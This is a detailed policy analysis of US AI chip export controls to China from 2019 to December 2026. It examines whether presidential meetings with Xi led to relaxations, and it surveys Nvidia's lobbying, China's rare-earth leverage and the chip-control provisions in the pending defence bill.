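Huawei gained much less from a similar promise. BIS had put the company on the Entity List in May 2019. When Trump met Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka that June, the two agreed to resume trade talks, and Trump said American companies could keep selling to Huawei where the sale raised no great security problem. The Commerce Department took almost five months to grant the first licences. In the meantime it listed 46 more Huawei affiliates, and in 2020 it extended American controls to chips that foreign factories made for the company. Some suppliers kept their licences for years, but Huawei lost access to the factories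 that had made its best chips.

People remember both cases because the president promised relief. Including them in a tally would overstate how often talks lead to relief, which is a reason to leave them out.

### A meeting each November, 2022 to 2024

Biden's three meetings with Xi brought no relaxation of the controls. BIS issued a major chip rule within 40 days of each meeting, before it in 2022 and 2023 and after it in 2024. A month after the Bali meeting in 2022, BIS also added three dozen organisations to the Entity List, including the memory maker YMTC and the AI chip designer Cambricon.

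Xi complained about American technology restrictions at all three meetings. The White House answered in 2023 that it would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used to undermine national security, and it did not offer the controls as part of a trade bargain. The two leaders did agree at Woodside, near San Francisco, to open government talks on the risks of AI, and in Lima they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. BIS restricted HBM sixteen days after the Lima meeting, so agreement on AI safety did not depend on a concession over chips.

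These dates are weak evidence of diplomatic intent. The leaders met around the yearly G20 and APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) summits, which fell in November in all three years. BIS was revising its October 2022 rule about once a year, and that alone would put new rules close to the meetings.

### The H20: restricted in April 2025, released by August

Trump's second term broke this pattern, although it began with another restriction. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, saying the chip might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed the requirement six days later and expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. The two countries were in a tariff war, and China had just begun to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals needed to make magnets, motors and electronics.

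Ministers from both sides agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs. The United States soon complained that rare earths were arriving too slowly, and in late May it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. A few days later their ministers met in London and agreed on a framework under which China would speed up rare-earth exports and the United States would withdraw some of its recent measures. The United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

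Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then linked the decision to the rare-earth agreement, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the administration had used in Geneva and London. These statements are good evidence that trade talks mattered, but those talks were between ministers. The presidents' call may have rescued them, since it came after a quarrel and just before the London meeting. Neither government's account of the call mentions the H20.

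The prospect of a meeting also seems to have influenced policy. Tom's Hardware's *Trump eases China export restrictions to aid trade talks* summarises a Financial Times report that the administration had for months encouraged BIS to avoid tough moves on China. The aim was to protect the trade talks and help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. If that is right, Washington was relaxing its controls partly to get a summit, whereas people usually assume that summits lead to relaxation. More than 20 former American officials wrote to the administration asking it to block the H20 again, warning that the reversal would encourage China to ask for further exceptions.

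Nvidia was still waiting for the licences at the start of August. Huang met Trump again, BIS began issuing the licences within days, and on 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent. AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. Trump negotiated this last step with the two American companies, without Xi's involvement.

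Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and promoted domestic alternatives such as Huawei's, according to Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table*. Even if Xi had asked for the chip in June, his government had lost interest in it by the autumn and did not act as though it had won a concession.

### Busan and the H200

Trump and Xi spoke again on 19 September 2025, mainly about trade and the sale of the video app TikTok. Ten days later BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, which had previously faced the same restrictions as their listed parent only if BIS named them too. The new rule automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which brought in thousands of Chinese companies at once. China replied on 9 October with sweeping export controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional tariff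 of 100 per cent.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The day before, Trump had called Nvidia's Blackwell chip "super-duper" and said he might raise it with Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). After the meeting, he told reporters that they had discussed semiconductors and that China would talk to Nvidia and others about taking chips. But he said, "We're not talking about the Blackwell". Evertiq reports that he had told Xi the matter was between China and Nvidia, with the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee". Huang had said that same week that Nvidia had not applied for licences because China had made clear it did not want the company there.

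The published terms do not include any chip sales. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists four American actions: lower tariffs, longer tariff exemptions, a one-year suspension of measures against Chinese shipping, and a one-year suspension of the subsidiaries rule from 10 November. China agreed to suspend its October rare-earth controls and to issue general licences for gallium, germanium and other minerals. It also agreed to end its investigations of American semiconductor companies and to buy at least 25 million tons of soybeans a year.

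Suspending the subsidiaries rule relaxed the controls, but it did little for Chinese companies that wanted to buy AI chips, because those chips need a licence for any buyer in China, listed or not. The suspension mattered more to subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers, which could go on buying less advanced American tools and parts. The rule was also only a month old, so China had won relief from a measure introduced after the two leaders spoke in September.

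The H200 decision came on 8 December, 39 days after Busan. Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* that Trump said he had informed Xi, who "responded positively", and that he left out the Blackwell and Rubin chips. Boak saw the decision as reflecting the influence of Huang, who was close to the president. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) focused instead on how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi.

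The dates fit either reading. By 21 November, reporters already knew that officials were considering H200 sales. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 24 November, and Huang met Trump on 3 December to discuss export controls. The call cannot have started the idea, but it could have helped settle the decision. Trump said he "informed" Xi, which describes a decision he had already made. Trump may also have made an unpublished promise in Busan, but Beijing later held back the chips, which would be odd if it had bargained for them.

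There is better evidence that the truce stopped Washington from taking new measures against China. In the same month the administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against American telephone networks, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper says officials feared that sanctions would damage the trade agreement.

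### Three summits in 2026

Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 at the last minute. On the day the leaders met, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 chips if ten companies bought the maximum. Nvidia had not delivered any, according to the Reuters story, which Aaj News carried as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

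The timing of these licences matters because any granted during the summit would look like a result of it. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* puts the clearances shortly before the meeting, but the same site's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* puts them shortly after. The Reuters story doesn't date the decisions, but it describes purchases that had already stalled and quotes Lutnick telling senators in April that Beijing had not yet let its companies buy the chips. Washington had therefore probably approved at least some of the buyers weeks before Trump left for China.

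American officials also gave accounts of the leaders' discussions that conflict less than they first appear to. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip export controls had not come up when the leaders met, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed the H200. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes another American remark that the issue "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Greer was speaking about American controls and about one meeting within a two-day visit. By then Washington already allowed H200 sales, and Greer said that the purchases were up to China, so a conversation about the H200 would have been largely about Beijing's restrictions.

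The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit mentions neither chips nor export controls. The summit's main new institution, a Board of Trade, gives the two governments a standing channel for trade concessions, but it covers only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes AI chips. China announced a dialogue on AI. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence on chip controls partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting them relaxed as China's own industry advanced.

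By September Xi did want easier access to advanced chips and an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026). He left Washington with neither. The main economic result was a two-month extension of the trade truce, to 10 January 2027, which Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had agreed on the night before the presidents met. The extension appears to push technology restrictions into the next round of negotiations, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, also count AI among the differences that the visit left unresolved.

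The two governments again made some progress on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Trump does sometimes trade security measures for better relations with Xi. After the May summit his administration postponed a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, and MercoPress quotes him calling such sales "a very good negotiating tool". A concession on chips would have fit this pattern, so its absence from all three summits is more informative.

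The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect and three days after its release. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026) and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. At the talks Trump sat between Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the new restrictions (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing blamed the restrictions on divisions within the administration, and so had every reason to stay on good terms with Trump himself.

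Trump said in an interview afterwards that he and Xi had talked about AI throughout the dinner and that he wanted Nvidia to be able to sell to China (Diniar, *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok*, 2026, in Indonesian). In the same interview he said he would allow Blackwell sales "in two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. His term ends in January 2029, so that date could fall after he has left office (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). On 30 November he again ruled out Blackwell for China (Times of Oman, *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips*, 2026).

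Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that the government had "curtailed" remote access (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip dispute as unresolved and quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls.

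A fourth meeting this year is due at the G20 summit in Miami, Florida, on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The leaders still have to settle the truce, which expires on 10 January, and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side. AsiaOne describes both as matters for the summit and does not mention chip controls among them.

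### Did the talks cause the relaxations?

The leaders have been in touch so often that, for recent years, a change to the controls within 90 days of a meeting is almost no evidence of a link. About 1,500 days passed between the first chip rule and 5 December 2026, and roughly three quarters of them fall within 90 days of one of the ten meetings and calls since 2022. Every day since early March 2025 does, so any change BIS made in that period, whether it tightened or loosened the controls, would have come close to a contact between the presidents.

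At least 90 days have passed since five of the seven in-person meetings (Bali, Woodside, Lima, Busan and Beijing), and only Busan was followed by a relaxation within that time. Tightening was more common than relaxation near the meetings. BIS issued new restrictions within 31 days of five of the seven (Bali, Woodside, Lima, Busan and Shenzhen), and the remote-access rule came 53 days after a sixth, Washington. Beijing is the only meeting with no major tightening in the 90 days before or after it.

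One relaxation in five meetings is very little evidence. Even if each meeting were an independent trial with the same chance of leading to a relaxation, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from below 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. In fact, the meetings are not independent, because they involve two American presidents with different policies, and the four held under Trump belong to one continuous negotiation.

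Including the 2025 calls does not help much, because the same events are then counted several times. The H200 announcement came within 90 days of the September call, the Busan meeting and the November call, so it counts as a success for all three. Only two separate periods of loosening followed any of the ten meetings and calls. In the summer of 2025 the US eased its curbs on software and the H20, and between November 2025 and January 2026 it eased the subsidiaries rule and its curbs on the H200.

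In both periods, Washington withdrew restrictions it had recently imposed. It restricted chip-design software in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. It restricted the H20 in April and promised licences in July. The subsidiaries rule lasted from late September to early November. The 2018 ban on ZTE was similarly short-lived. Each time, China ended up roughly where it had been a few months earlier. On this record, talks are fairly good at undoing recent restrictions.

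The H200 is the exception, since it was far more powerful than anything China could legally buy at the time. Permission to sell it is also the relaxation with the weakest documented link to a meeting. The terms of the Busan agreement do not include it, and Trump announced it more than a month later, presenting it as a policy for American jobs and taxpayers. Nvidia had lobbied for such sales, and China's hold over rare earths gave Washington a reason to avoid a new quarrel. Jeff Moon, a former American trade official, thinks Trump eased up in 2025 because China cut off mineral supplies, according to JC Post's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). All of these pressures were present at once, so the order of events does not show which of them led to the relaxation.

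In 2026, three summits in seven months produced no relaxation, even though Nvidia wanted to sell more, China still controlled the rare earths, and Xi was asking for chips by September. This is a little more evidence that meetings alone do not lead to relaxation. The simplest explanation is that Trump had already given Xi what he was willing to give in December 2025, and saw little reason to offer Blackwell while Beijing was refusing the H200.

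The talks may have had a larger effect on restrictions that Washington never issued, which a table of changes cannot show. The 2025 Financial Times report and the paused Salt Typhoon sanctions both suggest this. For more than a year after Busan, BIS issued no new chip control as important as the yearly rules of 2022 to 2024. The remote-access rule ended that restraint three days before a summit, while the truce was still in force, so by November 2026 the talks were no longer enough to prevent a major new control.

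## Statements, lobbying and bills: what would have to hold for another relaxation

Three summits in 2026 produced no concession on chips. A further relaxation would need agreement among several parties with different aims. Trump has to favour it, the officials who draft the rules have to carry it out, and Congress has to leave him the power to relax the controls. Beijing also has to want what he offers, or few of the chips will reach Chinese companies. All of them describe their aims in public, but often while bargaining, so their statements need checking against what they did next.

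### How reliable the public statements are

Trump usually follows through when he announces a decision together with its terms, as he did with the H200 and, in 2018, with ZTE. His speculation has been much less reliable. In August 2025 he told reporters he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent, but BIS never permitted it. His remark in November 2026 about allowing Blackwell sales in "two years or three years" looks like more speculation.

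Officials' denials deserve even less weight. In June 2025, around the time of the London talks, American officials said they were not trading AI chips for rare earths. In July, Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. The administration always has a reason to deny such trades, because it defends the controls on national security grounds and critics can ask why it would trade security for concessions. The omission of chips from the summit fact sheets is therefore weak evidence that nobody discussed them.

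### Why the administration sells

Trump gave domestic reasons when he announced the H200 sales. He wrote that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and he complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" chips that nobody wanted. His advisers have added a strategic reason. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and Sacks has argued that keeping Nvidia out of China leaves the market to Huawei. (The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting and that it helped turn them against the H20.)

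These motives lead to different predictions. If Trump mainly wants the money, H200 sales have been disappointing. They brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and the government collects at most a quarter of their value. A faster chip might sell better, which would give him a reason to allow one.

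If the aim is to keep China dependent on US chips, Washington only needs to allow sales of a chip better than Huawei's best. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is nearly twice that of the Ascend 950DT. But Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027, with about twice the 950's speed, or a TPP of roughly 16,000. Once Huawei can make that chip in large numbers, the same aim will be a reason to allow sales of something faster than the H200.

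If Trump mainly wants good relations with Xi, he can offer other things, such as lower tariffs or fewer arms for Taiwan. Beijing may well value those more than chips it has discouraged its companies from buying.

### A divided administration

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally takes responsibility for its own rules. When it announced the remote-access rule in November 2026, however, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The statement reads like a disclaimer. Commerce officials may have opposed the rule, or they may only have wanted the chip industry to complain to someone else. In either case, Commerce, which grants the licences, was not the department pushing for tighter limits.

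The split seems to depend on the chip, and the Commerce Department has not always been the more lenient side. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Lutnick had joined Rubio and Greer in advising Trump not to offer Blackwell at Busan, but Lutnick's department has since licensed the H200. Bessent's position is also mixed. He negotiates the trade truce with He Lifeng, but his department helped write a rule that angered Beijing three days before a summit.

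Treasury's part in the rule makes it harder to believe that hardliners imposed the restrictions without the negotiators' knowledge, which is roughly Beijing's explanation. The rule may have been a response to domestic pressure. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Huang, and the administration had good reason to show Congress that it was acting. Or Treasury may have wanted a restriction it could give up later, as Washington gave up several new ones in 2025. Before the truce expires, Washington could offer to raise the remote-access rule's threshold or grant licences generously. No official has said that this is the plan.

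### Nvidia's lobbying and the scandal

Nvidia has had more success with Trump than with Congress. Huang met with Trump shortly before the decisions on the H20 and the H200. In Congress, the company relied on paid lobbying and trade associations. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier bill of his.

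In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Most of the industry took the same side. That month, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a joint letter to congressional leaders. According to Roll Call, Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies.

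The scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Trump assured Nvidia's board that Huang was no security risk, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Justice and Commerce departments are investigating whether buyers of Nvidia's chips illegally sent them on to China.

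This has already changed what Nvidia is willing to say. Banks ended his complaint at the hearing with "and now you're saying you're for it?", although Huang said he did not recall the lobbying remark. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American government audits. Being under investigation also puts Nvidia in a weak position to ask for looser rules. Trump has personally vouched for Huang, so critics would call any new concession to Nvidia a favour to a friend.

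Support for tighter controls predates the scandal, though. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a chip-tracking bill 42 to 0 in March, eight months before Huang resigned. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes the bills as months in the making and says criticism of Huang got them moving. If the investigations clear Nvidia, the company may recover some of its influence, but most of these lawmakers already wanted limits.

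### What Beijing has asked for

Beijing has mostly asked for access to what it needs to make chips and for relief for its companies. The Financial Times reported that, before a possible summit in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials told policy experts in Washington that they wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory. It also reported that He Lifeng's team had raised the matter in trade talks. At Woodside in 2023, Xi asked Biden to lift unilateral sanctions and treat Chinese companies fairly, a request that covers the Entity List. Beijing has directed most of its pressure over chipmaking tools at the Dutch and Japanese governments.

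Finished American chips were a lower priority for China than HBM until September 2026, when Xi asked for easier access to them. This ranking makes sense for a government that wants its own chip industry, because imported HBM would let Huawei make more Ascend chips, whereas imported H200s compete with them. The ranking also makes a deal harder to reach. Trump's advisers want to sell chips so that China depends on American technology, and HBM would help China do without it.

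Beijing's main leverage is its hold on mineral supplies. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths and makes most of the strong magnets that use them. It has introduced its main export controls on these materials within days of American measures.

| Chinese control | Date | American measure just before | Status under the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 3 December 2024 | HBM and tools rule, 2 December | Suspended until 27 November 2026 in the original terms |
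| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs, 2 April | Not suspended, but China promised general licences |
| Wider rare-earth controls, including on some goods made abroad | 9 October 2025 | Subsidiaries rule, 29 September | Suspended until 10 November 2026, then extended with the truce to 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 controls closely resembled the American ones. It claimed authority over foreign products that contained small amounts of its rare earths, and said it would judge applications case by case when the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. That put the suppliers of Nvidia and its competitors directly at risk.

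In the short run this leverage is strong. It probably helped China regain access to the H20 and the design software in 2025, and fear of losing the minerals again may explain why Washington imposed so few controls in the following year. But each cut-off encourages other countries to pay for new mines and refineries, which will weaken China's hold on supply over the coming years, and a new cut-off would end the tariff relief that Chinese exporters enjoy.

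China's threat of countermeasures against the remote-access rule in November 2026 should be read with those costs in mind. Beijing had also denounced the plan to put three chip bills into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but its objections did not stop Congress. In a statement earlier in the year, China argued that such measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order". Neither protest named a specific penalty. China has usually retaliated without a long public warning, so vague threats reveal little about what it will do.

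If the truce lapses on 10 January 2027, the subsidiaries rule and the October rare-earth controls can both return. Both governments would lose from that, so another extension is more likely than either a collapse or a broad deal over chips. An extension would leave the chip controls unchanged.

### The three bills in Congress

On 8 December 2026 House Republicans released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It contains versions of the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Together these measures would remove several concessions that Trump could otherwise offer Xi.

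**The AI Overwatch Act.** Shepardson and Freifeld cite Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under Biden, as saying that the bill's December text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. If the licensing requirement becomes law, the administration could still grant individual licences for remote access, but it could no longer drop the requirement itself as a concession in the talks.

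An earlier version shows how the bill works in detail. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered it as an amendment to the House's defence bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It sorts data-centre chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips to China and a few other countries, and to companies based there. A chip counts as restricted if it meets any of these tests:

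- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21;
- a first sale after 1 January 2026 and a speed above the limits that BIS set in 2023, such as a TPP of 4,800.

The H200 passes all three tests, with a TPP of 15,832, a density of about 19.4, and sales that began in 2024. The B300's TPP of about 54,000 is far above the 21,000 limit. The B30A, a China-only Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly developing in 2025, would also exceed the limit, because half the B300's speed is about 27,000. The third test would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China that falls just under the limit. In effect, Congress would restrict China to American chips of the H200's generation, even as those chips age.

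"Covered" chips are the larger group, which includes the H200. The H20 is also covered, because the June text includes any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second and the H20 has 4,000. HBM appears to be covered too, since BIS lists it in the same product category as AI chips. For this group, BIS would have to send the proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days for submissions made between 10 July and 7 September. BIS would have to name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the sale would not help China's military, reduce the supply of chips for Americans or harm America's lead in total installed computing power.

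Congress could block the sale during those 30 days, but only by enacting a joint resolution. Both houses would have to pass it, and the president would be unlikely to sign a resolution against a sale his own administration proposed. Congress would then have to override his veto, and he can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to issue one. Congress reviews large arms sales in much the same way. In 2019 it voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. In practice, the review would delay a large order of H200s and draw attention to it, but a president could still approve it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* nonetheless presents the review as a power to block exports.

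Two other provisions of the June text would have affected H200 exports immediately. One would have ended every existing licence for covered chips to China, including those for the ten or so companies that the Commerce Department had cleared. The other would have required BIS to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the commerce secretary sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text set no deadline for that strategy, so an administration that wanted to allow sales could have shortened the freeze by submitting it quickly. Negotiators have changed the bill since June, and these provisions may not have survived.

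The **Chip Security Act** deals with smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that the House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and software that verifies a chip's location.

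Location checks can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing would take at least about 45 milliseconds. Audits are easier to evade. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the schedule can prepare for them.

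The bill would not forbid any sale, and it could make relaxation easier to defend in Washington because officials would know more about where the chips went. But it would make buying the chips harder to defend in Beijing. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain possible tracking functions and "backdoors" in the H20, and it cited American proposals of this kind.

The **MATCH Act**, the bill on chipmaking machines, would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on selling such equipment to China, according to Faisal. If they do not, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies, chiefly ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

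Negotiators softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but the bill would now let them do so with American permission. McGuire told Reuters that the December text would still forbid the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies may now sell to China. The Act may matter more to the presidents' talks than the ban on Blackwell. Trump says he does not want to sell Blackwell yet, but Beijing also wants better access to tools, which he might have offered without the Act.

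### Why some want a defence bill without them

Supporters of a "clean" defence bill, one without the chip provisions, argue that complicated trade rules deserve their own debate. The armed forces need the bill every year, so lawmakers have to accept or reject everything in it at once. Supporters also object to the provisions on commercial grounds. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) presents a clean bill as a way to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

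In their September letter, the industry groups focused on trust. According to Roll Call, they wrote that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology does harm, because foreign customers will start to doubt the products. The Chinese regulator's questions about the H20 suggest that this worry has some basis, at least in China. The groups also argued that the bills would stifle innovation and hand the lead in AI to competitors, and that the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy with the allies whose help the controls need. The last point is serious because the Netherlands and Japan joined the controls on chipmaking tools in 2023 after negotiation, and a threat could make them less willing to enforce the limits they already have.

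The June text would also bar BIS from adjusting the technical limits until two years after the commerce secretary delivered the AI strategy, and chips change a great deal in two years. Supporters of the bills want that rigidity because they think Trump has used his flexibility badly. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that backs the AI Overwatch Act, is gentler with Trump, describing the bill as writing his own ban on Blackwell-class sales into law and as putting American customers first.

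The argument about competitors is weakest for Blackwell chips. Trump already forbids their sale to China, so an 18-month ban would not reduce Nvidia's current sales. The argument is stronger for tracking and tools, where the bills would change what companies do.

### How the GAIN AI Act fell in 2025

Congress came close to passing a similar law a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that it passed the Senate as part of the defence bill but was dropped from the final legislation. Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it, with backing from the White House.

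House and Senate negotiators published a defence bill without it on 7 December 2025, and Trump announced the H200 sales the next day. He may have waited until Congress could no longer easily respond, although the timing could also be chance. The H200 rule kept part of the idea by requiring sellers to certify that American orders will not be delayed. But BIS can repeal that condition at any time, which it could not do with a law.

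The 2026 bills have got further. Committee leaders added them to the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, when the ban on Blackwell-class sales was shortened from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The administration had not yet taken a public position on them. Senate Democrats held up the defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran, and it did not move until after the November elections. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last person whose consent the bills needed, agreed to them on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

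By 9 December all three bills were in the House's final text, whereas the GAIN AI Act had been dropped before that stage. The House could vote that week. The Senate still had to pass the same text, and then Trump had to decide whether to sign it.

### Whether Trump could get round the law

Trump vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, the only override of his first term. A second veto would risk another override, and he would have to explain why he was rejecting a ban that matches his own stated policy.

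A waiver would be more convenient, and many laws on sanctions and trade let the president set aside a restriction if he declares that the national interest requires it. The new section on chip exports in Mast's June amendment contains no such power. Reuters mentioned none when it described the December text, but a short news story could easily leave one out, so that text may or may not include a waiver. This is the most important detail in the bill for predicting a relaxation, because a broad waiver would turn the ban into a reporting requirement.

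Trump has also declined to enforce a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban from January 2025. He postponed enforcement for a year while he arranged a sale. Doing the same for chips would be harder, because the June text would require officials to refuse the licence. To allow a chip sale, they would have to either issue a licence against an explicit legal duty or let Nvidia ship without one. Nvidia would know that a later administration could still prosecute it years later.

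### Dates and forecasts

Several decisions are expected close together, and the first could affect the others. The defence bill may reach Trump for signature around the time he and Xi are due to meet in Miami.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends, and any bill it has not passed dies |
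| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold need licences |
| Around the end of May 2027 | The 150 days for allies under the MATCH Act run out, if the bill becomes law in late December |
| Around the end of June 2028 | The 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales ends, on the same assumption |

Trump's forecast for allowing Blackwell sales to China was two or three years from November 2026, which means November 2028 at the earliest. The 18-month ban would lapse about five months before that. If he meant what he said, the ban barely constrains him, which may be why the White House has not fought it as openly as it fought the GAIN AI Act. The ban is also short enough that its supporters would need to renew it in 2028, during a presidential election campaign.

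Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, according to Faisal. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so this forecast is more careful than a politician's remark, although companies also like to set expectations they can beat. The sales forecast reflects Beijing's attitude as well as Washington's, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s even though it is licensed to sell them. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

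Taken together, these forecasts make licensed Blackwell sales before mid-2028 unlikely. A smaller relaxation is easier to imagine, such as generous licences for remote access, fewer conditions on the H200 or another suspension of the subsidiaries rule. The position on each condition in early December 2026 was as follows:

- Trump wants to sell China more of the chips he already allows: met. He said after the Shenzhen summit that he wanted Nvidia to be able to sell there.
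- Trump wants to sell Blackwell now: unmet. He ruled it out on 30 November.
- The departments that draft the rules favour relaxation: unmet. Treasury and the National Security Council have just written a new restriction.
- Nvidia is in a position to press for it: unmet while the investigations continue.
- Beijing has the leverage to ask for it: met, through its minerals and the truce deadline.
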